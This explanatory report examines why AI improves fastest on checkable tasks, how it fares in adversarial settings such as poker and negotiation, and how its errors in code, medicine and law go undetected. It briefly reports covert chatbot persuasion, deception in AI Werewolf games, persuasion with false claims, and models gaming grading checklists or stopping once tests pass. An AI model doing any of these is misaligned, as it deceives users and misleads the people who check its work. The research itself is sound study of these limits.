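Recent results from robotics, the field from which Lee took the concept, also complicate the argument. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published less than three weeks after Lee's article, ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older system. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On precision tasks, the odds did not measurably improve in that year, then rose 21-fold. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the acceleration, and general-purpose language models now hold the top two places,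 ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

### Data, investment and demand

Mathematics and programming have other advantages besides easy checking. Toner mentions that both reward step-by-step thinking and that AI that can do them impresses people. Programming also makes money for AI companies, whose own staff know it well. Toner still considers automatic grading the main reason companies train so heavily on these subjects.

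Training data is another possible explanation, since programmers have published enormous amounts of code. Data can explain gaps in knowledge, such as the obscure occupational rules that models in ORQA could look up but not recall. It explains less well how AI surpasses the best people, because a system that imitates human work tends towards human performance. It also fits law poorly, since AI still does badly on some legal benchmarks even though courts and legislatures publish vast amounts of text.

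The effect of checkable results is hard to separate from the effect of companies' investment choices. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both subjects are easy to verify, but AI companies have also deliberately targeted both, so either factor could explain the acceleration.

In WeirdML V2, another measure in the same analysis, models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems and a computer scores the results. Progress on this measure hasn't accelerated in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models have to work without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, AI can improve slowly at a task that is easy to check because training hasn't focused on it. The evidence is thin, since Epoch AI had only about a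 year of data from before companies introduced reasoning models.

Commercial demand gives companies a reason to pursue progress in a field, but it does not explain why they succeed. Law, finance and medicine are large markets too. In robotics, the best systems improved much more slowly before this autumn than they have since, even though many start-ups were already competing to collect training data. The most plausible explanation is that companies invest where they expect customers, and that the same money buys far more practice in fields where checking is cheap.

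### Progress on work that is hard to score

Training on checkable problems gives AI models at least some improvement on other kinds of problems. Without this carry-over, large parts of most professions would be safe from AI for a long time. Toner reports that adding computer code to a model's training text improved its results on logical problems unrelated to code. Models trained on mathematics and programming have also learned methods that should be useful almost anywhere, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or dividing a problem into smaller parts. Researchers can't yet predict how much these methods will help with a particular new task.

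To track AI progress, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

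The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ. With an error of that size, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

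The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people does not necessarily mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

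METR's November update also included tasks that need human judgement to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the best models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. However, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, so the bar is apparently lower than the standard they would want for their own work. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

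AI is therefore getting better at some work that no computer can score, as Kinniment and colleagues also report. The cause is less clear. Skills may have carried over from mathematics and programming, or companies may have trained models on similar tasks with people or other models as graders. Toner found the same ambiguity in 2025 with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool for researching questions on the web. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

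#### Results from inside AI companies

AI companies' own work is a useful test because much of it is programming that nobody has tidied up for a benchmark. In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more verifiable ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared the companies' figures with horizons estimated from benchmark results. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

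Naam attributes part of the gap to selection, since machine-scorable benchmarks tend to leave out messy work. A similar gap appeared in METR's original study. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model of the time scored above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. But a comparison at 80% success may exaggerate the difference. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect system would fall short of 80% on tasks of every length. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one objection to the analysis.

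OpenAI's researchers use AI in a way that fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Toner guessed in 2025 that companies would find automatic checks for only a small proportion of the work people want from AI, but that skills gained from that work would carry over, letting companies train AI for much of the rest with small, hand-picked sets of examples. AI would still be uneven in that case, and in a later talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argued that its capabilities will remain extremely uneven.

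### Making work checkable

Developers can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, which anyone can mark with an answer key. Similarly, good test cases let people check a program without reading the code line by line.

For work without a single right answer, a developer can ask professionals to write criteria, have another AI model judge the work, or combine the two. A judge doesn't have to be able to do the work itself. Toner, a self-described terrible designer, can still tell a good logo from an amateur one, for example. AI models can judge almost anything, but their judgments may not match what people care about, and developers have to find out by trying.

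AI judges do not yet seem reliable enough to score complicated projects. Those in the Remote Labor Index overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, so at most slightly more than a third of the projects they accepted were good. Training on such judgements would reward more bad work than good. AI models have also performed poorly when scoring philosophical arguments.

Written criteria, like the checklists for business cases in BusinessCaseBench, help if professionals can say beforehand what good work contains. But in training, a model will learn to include whatever is on the list. If the list asks for three risks and a recommendation, the model can earn full marks with three trivial risks, unless the criteria also cover how important the risks are.

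#### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proof gives computer security a much stronger form of checking. Programmers often look for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't rule them out, because even a 100-byte input has about 10²⁴¹ possible values, too many to try. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but writing one used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

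In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI could do this kind of work on a large scale. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to fix them before it could complete a proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program can check proofs of this length, which no person could review.

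The proofs cover only certain properties. One type shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but the library could still calculate the wrong result. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof shows only that a particular model of the software meets a particular specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove. This holds even though their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with that choice.

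Memory errors are a convenient target because almost everyone agrees that programs shouldn't have them. Other professions have some similar requirements. A law firm could automatically check that a contract defines all its terms and that every cross-reference leads to the right clause. But it would be much harder to specify what the contract must do to protect the client, which is what the client is paying for.

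### Checks in training and checks in use

Developers may be able to check an AI system's answers during training even though the people who later use it cannot. Suppose a hospital has thousands of old scans from patients whose biopsies later showed whether they had cancer. A developer can score a model's answers against the biopsy results. A doctor who uses the model on a new patient's scan doesn't have a biopsy result yet, and the decision to order one may depend on the model's answer.

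Some tasks are easy to check but expensive to repeat at scale. For example, anyone can see whether a robot has folded a T-shirt properly, but a developer can't cheaply arrange and score millions of attempts with real shirts.

| | Easy to check in use | Hard to check in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check in training** | Formal proofs | Reading a scan before a biopsy |
| **Hard to check in training** | Folding a T-shirt | Company strategy |

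Checks in training mostly influence how good an AI system becomes. The system will still make some errors, and the checks available in use determine how many of them someone can catch and how much effort that takes. In the scan example, the model may become accurate enough for doctors to trust, but they have no quick way to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Checks can also improve results directly while a system is in use, because the system can make many attempts and keep one that passes, as with the Riemann proof. Toner describes how OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 88% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI after making 1,024 attempts at each problem and using an undisclosed method to choose an answer.

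Checking a model's work with the same tests used to train it is riskier than it looks. If those tests always pass a certain kind of faulty program, the model may have learned to write such programs, and a customer who runs the same tests will accept them too. To catch these faults, the customer needs a check that was not used in training, such as new tests from an independent programmer or a review by someone who knows what the software is for.

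## Fields with an opponent

Many professionals work against people who would gain from their mistakes. A lawyer in a dispute faces opposing counsel, a buyer negotiates with a supplier, a trader deals with other traders, and security staff defend a network against intruders. These are *adversarial settings*, in which someone with opposed interests reacts to each move. Practice in these settings is harder to score than a proof, because how good a move is depends on the opponent's reply.

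Three features make such settings difficult. *Opposed interests* means one side's loss is at least partly the other's gain. *Hidden information* means each side knows things the other doesn't, such as the lowest price it would accept. *Adaptation* means the other side learns from what you do, so it can learn to counter a method that has worked. Chess has opposed interests and adaptation, but both players can see the whole board. Poker has all three. Negotiations usually do too, though both sides may prefer a deal to no deal, so their interests are only partly opposed.

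### Maloo's argument

Ankit Maloo, in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an essay from February 2026, argues that AI is much weaker in adversarial settings than its documents suggest. The argument has four premises:

1. **Experts judge a document by how it will survive an opponent.** Outsiders judge whether it reads well. A litigator looks for the sentence that the other side will attack.
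2. **Developers train models on how documents look.** Human raters reward answers that seem helpful, polite and balanced, and nobody scores what the other side did next.
3. **The necessary knowledge is not in text.** An investor's published thesis leaves out how much money the investor risked, how they timed the purchase and what they would do if they turned out to be wrong.
4. **Models are therefore predictable.** A model with instructions to negotiate aggressively will do so consistently. It won't notice that the other side is testing it, so it won't change course.

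Maloo concludes that opponents will be able to exploit AI in litigation, negotiation and trading. More intelligence would not fix this, because models lack practice against people who punish predictable moves. Programming and formal proofs are safer because they resemble chess more than poker. In many jobs, the core technical work resembles chess, while dealing with clients and rivals resembles poker.

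The essay contains no measurements, so its premises need testing against other evidence. Its premise about experts is plausible and points to a real gap in benchmarks such as GDPval, whose graders never see what happens to a document after delivery. But experts can also be wrong about their opponents. For example, a litigator whose cases mostly settle may rarely learn which argument persuaded the other side.

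AI models are trained on checkable results as well as human ratings, but much of the training on checkable results is in mathematics and programming, where nobody is working against the model.

### Poker and Werewolf

Poker is a good test of the other two premises, because people can become skilled at it and every hand produces a score. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. Pluribus learned its basic strategy through self-play, starting with random moves against copies of itself. After each hand, it calculated how much better the alternatives would have done and shifted towards the better ones. This training took eight days on one server, would have cost about $144 in rented computing, and used no records of human play.

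Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played 10,000 hands against Pluribus, five at a time. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study one another's habits and the program's. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Its results were fairly steady over the 12 days of play, which suggests that nobody found a weakness to exploit.

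Adversarial skill therefore doesn't have to come from text or a human career. Pluribus also shows that a system can resist exploitation without detecting that someone is studying it. It plays a fixed strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits. Maloo writes that language models don't adjust when an opponent observes them, but wrongly treats this as a difference from Pluribus. Before it acts, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and it balances those actions so that a bet reveals little about its cards.

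A fixed strategy can be safe when it is part of a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a fair two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. The guarantee fails when there are more players, or when both sides can gain from a deal. Pluribus still won at six-player poker, but that doesn't guarantee success in a business negotiation.

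#### Language models at the table

Language models play poker much worse than specialised programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 model configurations each play 5,000 hands of two-player poker against a program from their company, GTO Wizard, that approximates equilibrium play. All 14 lost. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a program that folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16.

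Predictability was part of the problem, as Maloo would expect. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so the re-raise revealed how strong its hand was. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably easy to exploit, but they couldn't measure this because their own program doesn't adjust to its opponents. Some other errors had nothing to do with having an opponent, such as GPT-5.3 misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands.

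Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested whether better guidance would help. Their software identifies the kind of situation the model is in, retrieves the relevant advice from a library that experienced players wrote, and limits the model to reasonable actions. Against the same GTO Wizard program, this cut the losses by 49–61%:

| Model | Big blinds lost per 100 hands, without guidance | With guidance |
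|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |

Text can evidently convey much of what a poker player needs to know. The models could already explain the principles of the game, and Li and colleagues think their main difficulty was choosing which principle applied to a given hand. But the advice was useful because the players who wrote it had studied the output of poker programs that learned from millions of scored hands. Both tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may play better.

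Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, is designed to test adaptation more directly. In its poker matches, according to *Game Arena* (2026), each model sees the other's cards after every hand, even after a fold, which makes it much easier to learn an opponent's habits. The models also play each deal twice, with the hands swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

The platform also runs Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Oran Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking in January and could spot players whose votes contradicted their claims. The ranking compares models only with one another, so its leaders could still be weak players by human standards.

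Models may be better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), teams of AI werewolves won notably more often than teams of AI villagers, whichever model or prompts the researchers used. Werewolves start with an advantage because they know who is on which side, but the researchers attribute most of the gap to the models' trouble with incomplete information. An AI buyer would have the same problem when deciding whether to believe a supplier.

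### Persuasion

Models are very good at persuasion, which counts against Maloo's further claim that they write without anticipating how a reader will react. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

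The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

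AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later.

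These results show that a model trained largely on text can change what readers think and do, but not that it can beat an opponent. The listeners had little to lose by being persuaded, and nobody was arguing the other side, since the AI and the debaters talked to different people. In court, an opposing lawyer could answer each claim and would benefit from exposing a false one, and a limit on the length of briefs would remove some of AI's advantage. The models also had help, because Hackenburg and colleagues told them to use a persuasion strategy identified in earlier experiments.

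AI has much less influence when it has to wait for a subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

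Only 60% of the people given the secretly persuasive chatbot had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from the 60% who saw a mention, the average effect on them was about 0.057, still far below the 0.36 from one open conversation. Passing remarks seem much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users didn't know the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how AI would do against someone on their guard.

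### Opponents or missing outcomes?

In adversarial work, having too few outcomes to train on seems to be a bigger obstacle for AI than having an opponent. The poker program Pluribus faced skilled opponents and still became superhuman, because self-play gave it as many scored hands as it needed.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) supports this with a card game in which players hide their hands and can cancel one another's moves. Agents trained through self-play beat two open-source language models that had the same information in words. The models had little trouble with the rules, and one of them, Gemma, made only 21 illegal moves out of 135,319. They most likely lost because, unlike the agents, they had not practised this game, though larger commercial models might have done better.

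Practice can also teach a system to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In two miniature versions of poker, the program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) learned to exploit flawed opponents while remaining hard for an opponent with an equilibrium strategy to beat. Nobody has yet shown that this works in anything as complicated as a lawsuit.

Negotiation results are similar. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that general-purpose models negotiating with several buyers at once tended to accept the first good-enough offer, typically from the second-best buyer. A smaller model did better after training on the economic results of its deals, and it learned not to be misled by high opening bids from buyers who valued the goods less.

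But practice helps only if it resembles the real contest. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between different kinds of negotiating software. One agent had learned from one-to-one negotiations, and its rate of completed deals collapsed when rival agents competed for the same scarce customers. An agent with the same design that had trained against rivals avoided this collapse. It still failed because some of its inputs had different values in the tournament than in training, which a one-to-one test would not have revealed.

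Adversarial fields differ in how much useful practice they can provide:

| Work | Does the other side adapt? | Can developers get many scored outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | Yes | Yes, through self-play |
| Finding flaws in a program | Not while the code stays the same | Yes, by running the code |
| Negotiation | Yes | In simulation, but real deals are slow and often private |
| Trading | Yes | Yes, but old prices leave out reactions to new trades |
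| Litigation | Yes | Few, because cases are slow and many settle |

AI's strength in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders adapt to each other, contradicts Maloo less than it seems to. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence found a real jump in AI's ability to exploit software flaws, and Claude found long-unnoticed bugs while proving properties of the 123 open-source libraries. But this part of the work resembles chess, because a program doesn't change while an AI system examines it, and running the program can show whether a suspected flaw is real. Defending an organisation for months against intruders who learn from their failures is closer to poker, and success at finding flaws is weak evidence that AI can do it.

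A lack of measurable outcomes explains AI's limits least well in trading, where markets produce enormous numbers of prices and every completed trade has a measurable profit or loss. However, past prices can't show how other traders would have reacted to a large trade that nobody made. Maloo adds that a profitable signal loses its value once others detect it, and that they may fake the signal to exploit whoever follows it. More historical data won't fully solve these problems, because the opponents will have changed.

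AI's weakness in these fields therefore comes more from a shortage of useful outcomes than from the presence of an opponent, though those outcomes are scarce partly because opponents adapt. For litigation, this conclusion is based on how the work is organised rather than on measured results. If it is right, AI will improve first in negotiations that are frequent, similar and easy to score, such as routine purchasing, and later in one-off disputes.

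### When the opponent chooses the cases

Even if an AI performs well on average, an opponent can exploit its weaknesses. A program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against someone who chooses at random, so a test against that player would not reveal the weakness. The program loses every game to someone who notices the pattern. The poker results have the same limitation, since the language models might lose much more to a player who adapted to them.

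Brown and Sandholm recount a similar pattern in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, where AI systems beat top players but people learned to beat the systems as they gained experience. The systems' success in first matches therefore did not reliably predict how they would do in later ones.

In ordinary use, most cases arrive without regard to the system's weaknesses. An opponent can keep trying until something works. If the error rate is *p* and the tries are independent, then

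chance of at least one error in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A system that is right 99% of the time will therefore probably make an error within 100 tries. If its error rate falls to a tenth of that, the opponent needs about ten times as many tries, which may take little effort if software makes them. Real tries are not fully independent. A hundred nearly identical ones may all get the same correct response, but an opponent who learns from each response may succeed sooner than the table implies.

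The opponent can then use the same error again. Suppose a shop's AI system assesses 10,000 refund claims a month and wrongly approves 1% of them, or 100. A dishonest group finds a kind of claim that the system always approves, and submits 500 of them in one month. The error rate rises to 5.7% (600 of 10,500 claims), although nobody has changed the system since it passed its tests.

People can also be fooled repeatedly, but a human assessor might become suspicious after the tenth similar claim, and a colleague might judge the same claim differently. Many organisations may use the same AI model, so a weakness that someone discovers at one may exist at the others.

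The same arithmetic helps AI when it needs to succeed only once. Finding a real flaw in 1% of attempts is useful to a software company, but a security system that lets in 1% of intruders' attempts is a poor defence. AI can therefore be very good at finding flaws and still be too unreliable to protect a network alone.

The danger depends on how many tries opponents get and what they risk with each one. Anyone can send message after message to a public customer-service system, but a party to a lawsuit can make only a limited number of filings, and a negotiator who keeps testing the other side may lose the deal. The danger also depends on whether opponents gain more by exposing an error or by staying quiet about it. Opposing lawyers have good reason to point out a false citation in an AI-written brief, while a supplier may profit from not telling an AI buyer that it has misread a price.

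## How AI errors go undetected

An AI buyer that misreads a price costs its company money only if nobody notices before the company pays. The same is true of most AI errors, so an error rate says little about harm unless we also know how often someone catches the errors. This formula combines the two rates with how much people use the system and how serious each missed error is:

expected undetected harm = number of uses × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × average harm per undetected error

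The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that matters for the task. The detection rate is the share of those errors that someone or something catches before they do harm. Suppose an organisation uses each of two systems 1,000 times:

| | Error rate | Errors | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| System B | 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |

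System B makes a fifth as many errors as System A, but twice as many go undetected. Its users would have to catch 75% of its errors for the two systems to have the same number of undetected errors. A manager who compared only benchmark scores would choose System B, which is the worse choice if undetected errors are equally harmful in both systems.

A lower error rate can also reduce the share of errors people catch, because they may check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the share of errors its users catch falls from 90% to 75%. Undetected errors then rise from 10 to 12.5 per 1,000 uses.

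The longer a fault in an AI system goes unnoticed, the more errors it causes. If an insurer's system settles 500 claims a day and misreads a clause that applies to 2% of them, it gets 10 claims wrong each day. If someone notices the next day, the insurer has 10 claims to correct. After a month it has about 300, and after a year 3,650. The insurer finds the fault in all three cases, so the detection rate has to be based on how many wrong claims are stopped before payment, not on how many faults are eventually found.

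Organisations mostly rely on automatic tests, expert reviewers, opponents or the eventual outcome to reveal errors. How well each works depends on the profession.

### Automatic tests in software

Software is among the easiest kinds of work to check, but a program can pass its tests and still be dangerous. Functional tests run the program and check that it does what its users want. Many security flaws appear only when someone does what ordinary users never do, such as typing a database command into a name field.

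*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 186 features from real projects. Human programmers had written each feature with a security flaw and fixed it later. The agents received a description of each feature that didn't mention security. The best agent, which used the now outdated Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the features, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

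Newer models do better, but the gap between working code and secure code is still large. The security company Endor Labs runs a similar test on code that was once part of a security fix, and tells agents to follow good security practice. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed the functional tests on 82.1% of tasks, and passed both the functional tests and the hidden security tests on 34.1%. About 58% of its working solutions were insecure, compared with 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the earlier study.

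Both tests use features that people had already got wrong, so they exaggerate the risk in ordinary programming. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that, on 48 other tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code 94.2% of the time and secure code 87.1% of the time. On six of those tasks, the code was insecure in all five attempts, so comparing attempts would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers asked for secure code, the secure share rose to 91.2% but the working share fell to 88.8%.

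Agents may miss security flaws in their code because they stop too early. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks where both had produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant security risk, and often stopped once the functional tests passed. Training that included security planning and testing raised Qwen's share of secure solutions on one benchmark by 6.9 percentage points.

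Security scanners, which search code for known kinds of flaw, can miss flaws in AI-written code. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification to prove that certain flaws in such code were exploitable, and six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of them. Programmers can also be overconfident in code they write with AI. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an older experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure.

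#### Errors that spread

A missed mistake in software can also spoil later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 sequences of 20 requests each. Agents built each new feature on their code from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents never learned the results.

The ten agents completed about 95% of requests that they received one at a time, but only 51% of the sequences. Much of this drop would occur even if errors didn't spread, since 20 independent requests with a 95% chance each would all succeed only 36% of the time. A request failed about twice as often when the code beneath it contained a missed mistake, which is better evidence that errors spread. The agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the tests that failed. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents each time verification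 failed and let them try one repair, they completed 59% of the sequences. Some misses may have been due to unclear requests, which another AI model had written from the developers' tests.

Agents also copy flaws from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code about 35 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. An overlooked flaw can still multiply, much like the insurer's misread clause, except that each copy of the flaw may need its own repair.

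#### AI reviewers

A developer could ask an AI model to review the code, but results vary between studies. The models in *Broken by Default* recognised 78.7% of the proven flaws in their own code in review, and those tested by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues recognised 69.9%. Cuadron and Gupta's agents were right only 53% of the time about whether finished code was correct.

The two higher figures may be higher partly because they cover only flawed code. A reviewer that called everything flawed would score 100% on that measure, but it would be useless in practice and people would soon ignore it. Cuadron and Gupta's agents also had to recognise correct code, and they accepted and rejected work almost indiscriminately. Evaluations therefore need to report false-alarm rates alongside detection rates.

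### Expert review in medicine

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to check an AI system's suggestion and make the final decision. The main threat to this arrangement is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, from 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

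| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. These percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the researchers invented the "AI" suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. They also compared right suggestions only with wrong ones, so the results don't show whether the radiologists would have done better with no suggestions.

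A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers made that judgment 19 times both with and without AI, though there were only three of them.

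Warning doctors that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians did so even after such a warning.

Automation bias is also easy to overestimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but a resident might have made the same mistake without the suggestion. The brain scan study avoids this problem by measuring what each group did without AI.

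#### Harmful omissions

Reviewers find omissions harder to notice than false statements. Suppose a patient describes a severe headache, and an AI system gives sound advice about painkillers and rest but doesn't mention that a headache reaching full strength within a minute needs emergency care. A doctor who checks the answer sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong with it.

To catch an omission in AI medical advice, a doctor has to work out what a complete answer would contain, which is most of the work of writing one. A checklist of warning signs would help with dangers that somebody has foreseen. A patient using the system alone has neither the doctor nor the checklist. An accuracy score that counts only false statements will also miss omissions, so dangerous advice can still score well.

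#### Losing the skill to check

Regular use of AI may also erode the skills that reviewers need. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI-assisted work, cites a 2025 study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI in some procedures, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

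If AI caused the drop, the doctors lost about a fifth of their ability to find these growths unaided. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain the drop. Other researchers have disputed that AI was the cause, and the journal has published a correction to the study.

Bauer has a model of how much practice reviewers need. It assumes that they gain skill by working through cases in which AI fails, and lose it when they merely approve AI's work. Their skill stays constant when

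share of cases to work through = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is how fast unused skill fades, φ is how much a person learns from an AI failure, and π is how often AI fails. If γ and φ are equal, reviewers have to work through 77% of cases when AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The better the AI, the more cases people must work through to stay able to catch its errors.

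This result depends on the assumption that people learn only from real AI failures. A hospital could also train radiologists on old scans with known diagnoses, or add deliberate errors to their work. Either would let them practise without waiting for the AI to fail, and the required share could be much lower. The model still explains why occasional supervision of a very reliable system teaches people little about its mistakes.

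### Opposing lawyers

In court, the other side has a reason to look for errors. The best-known AI error in law is citing a case that doesn't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

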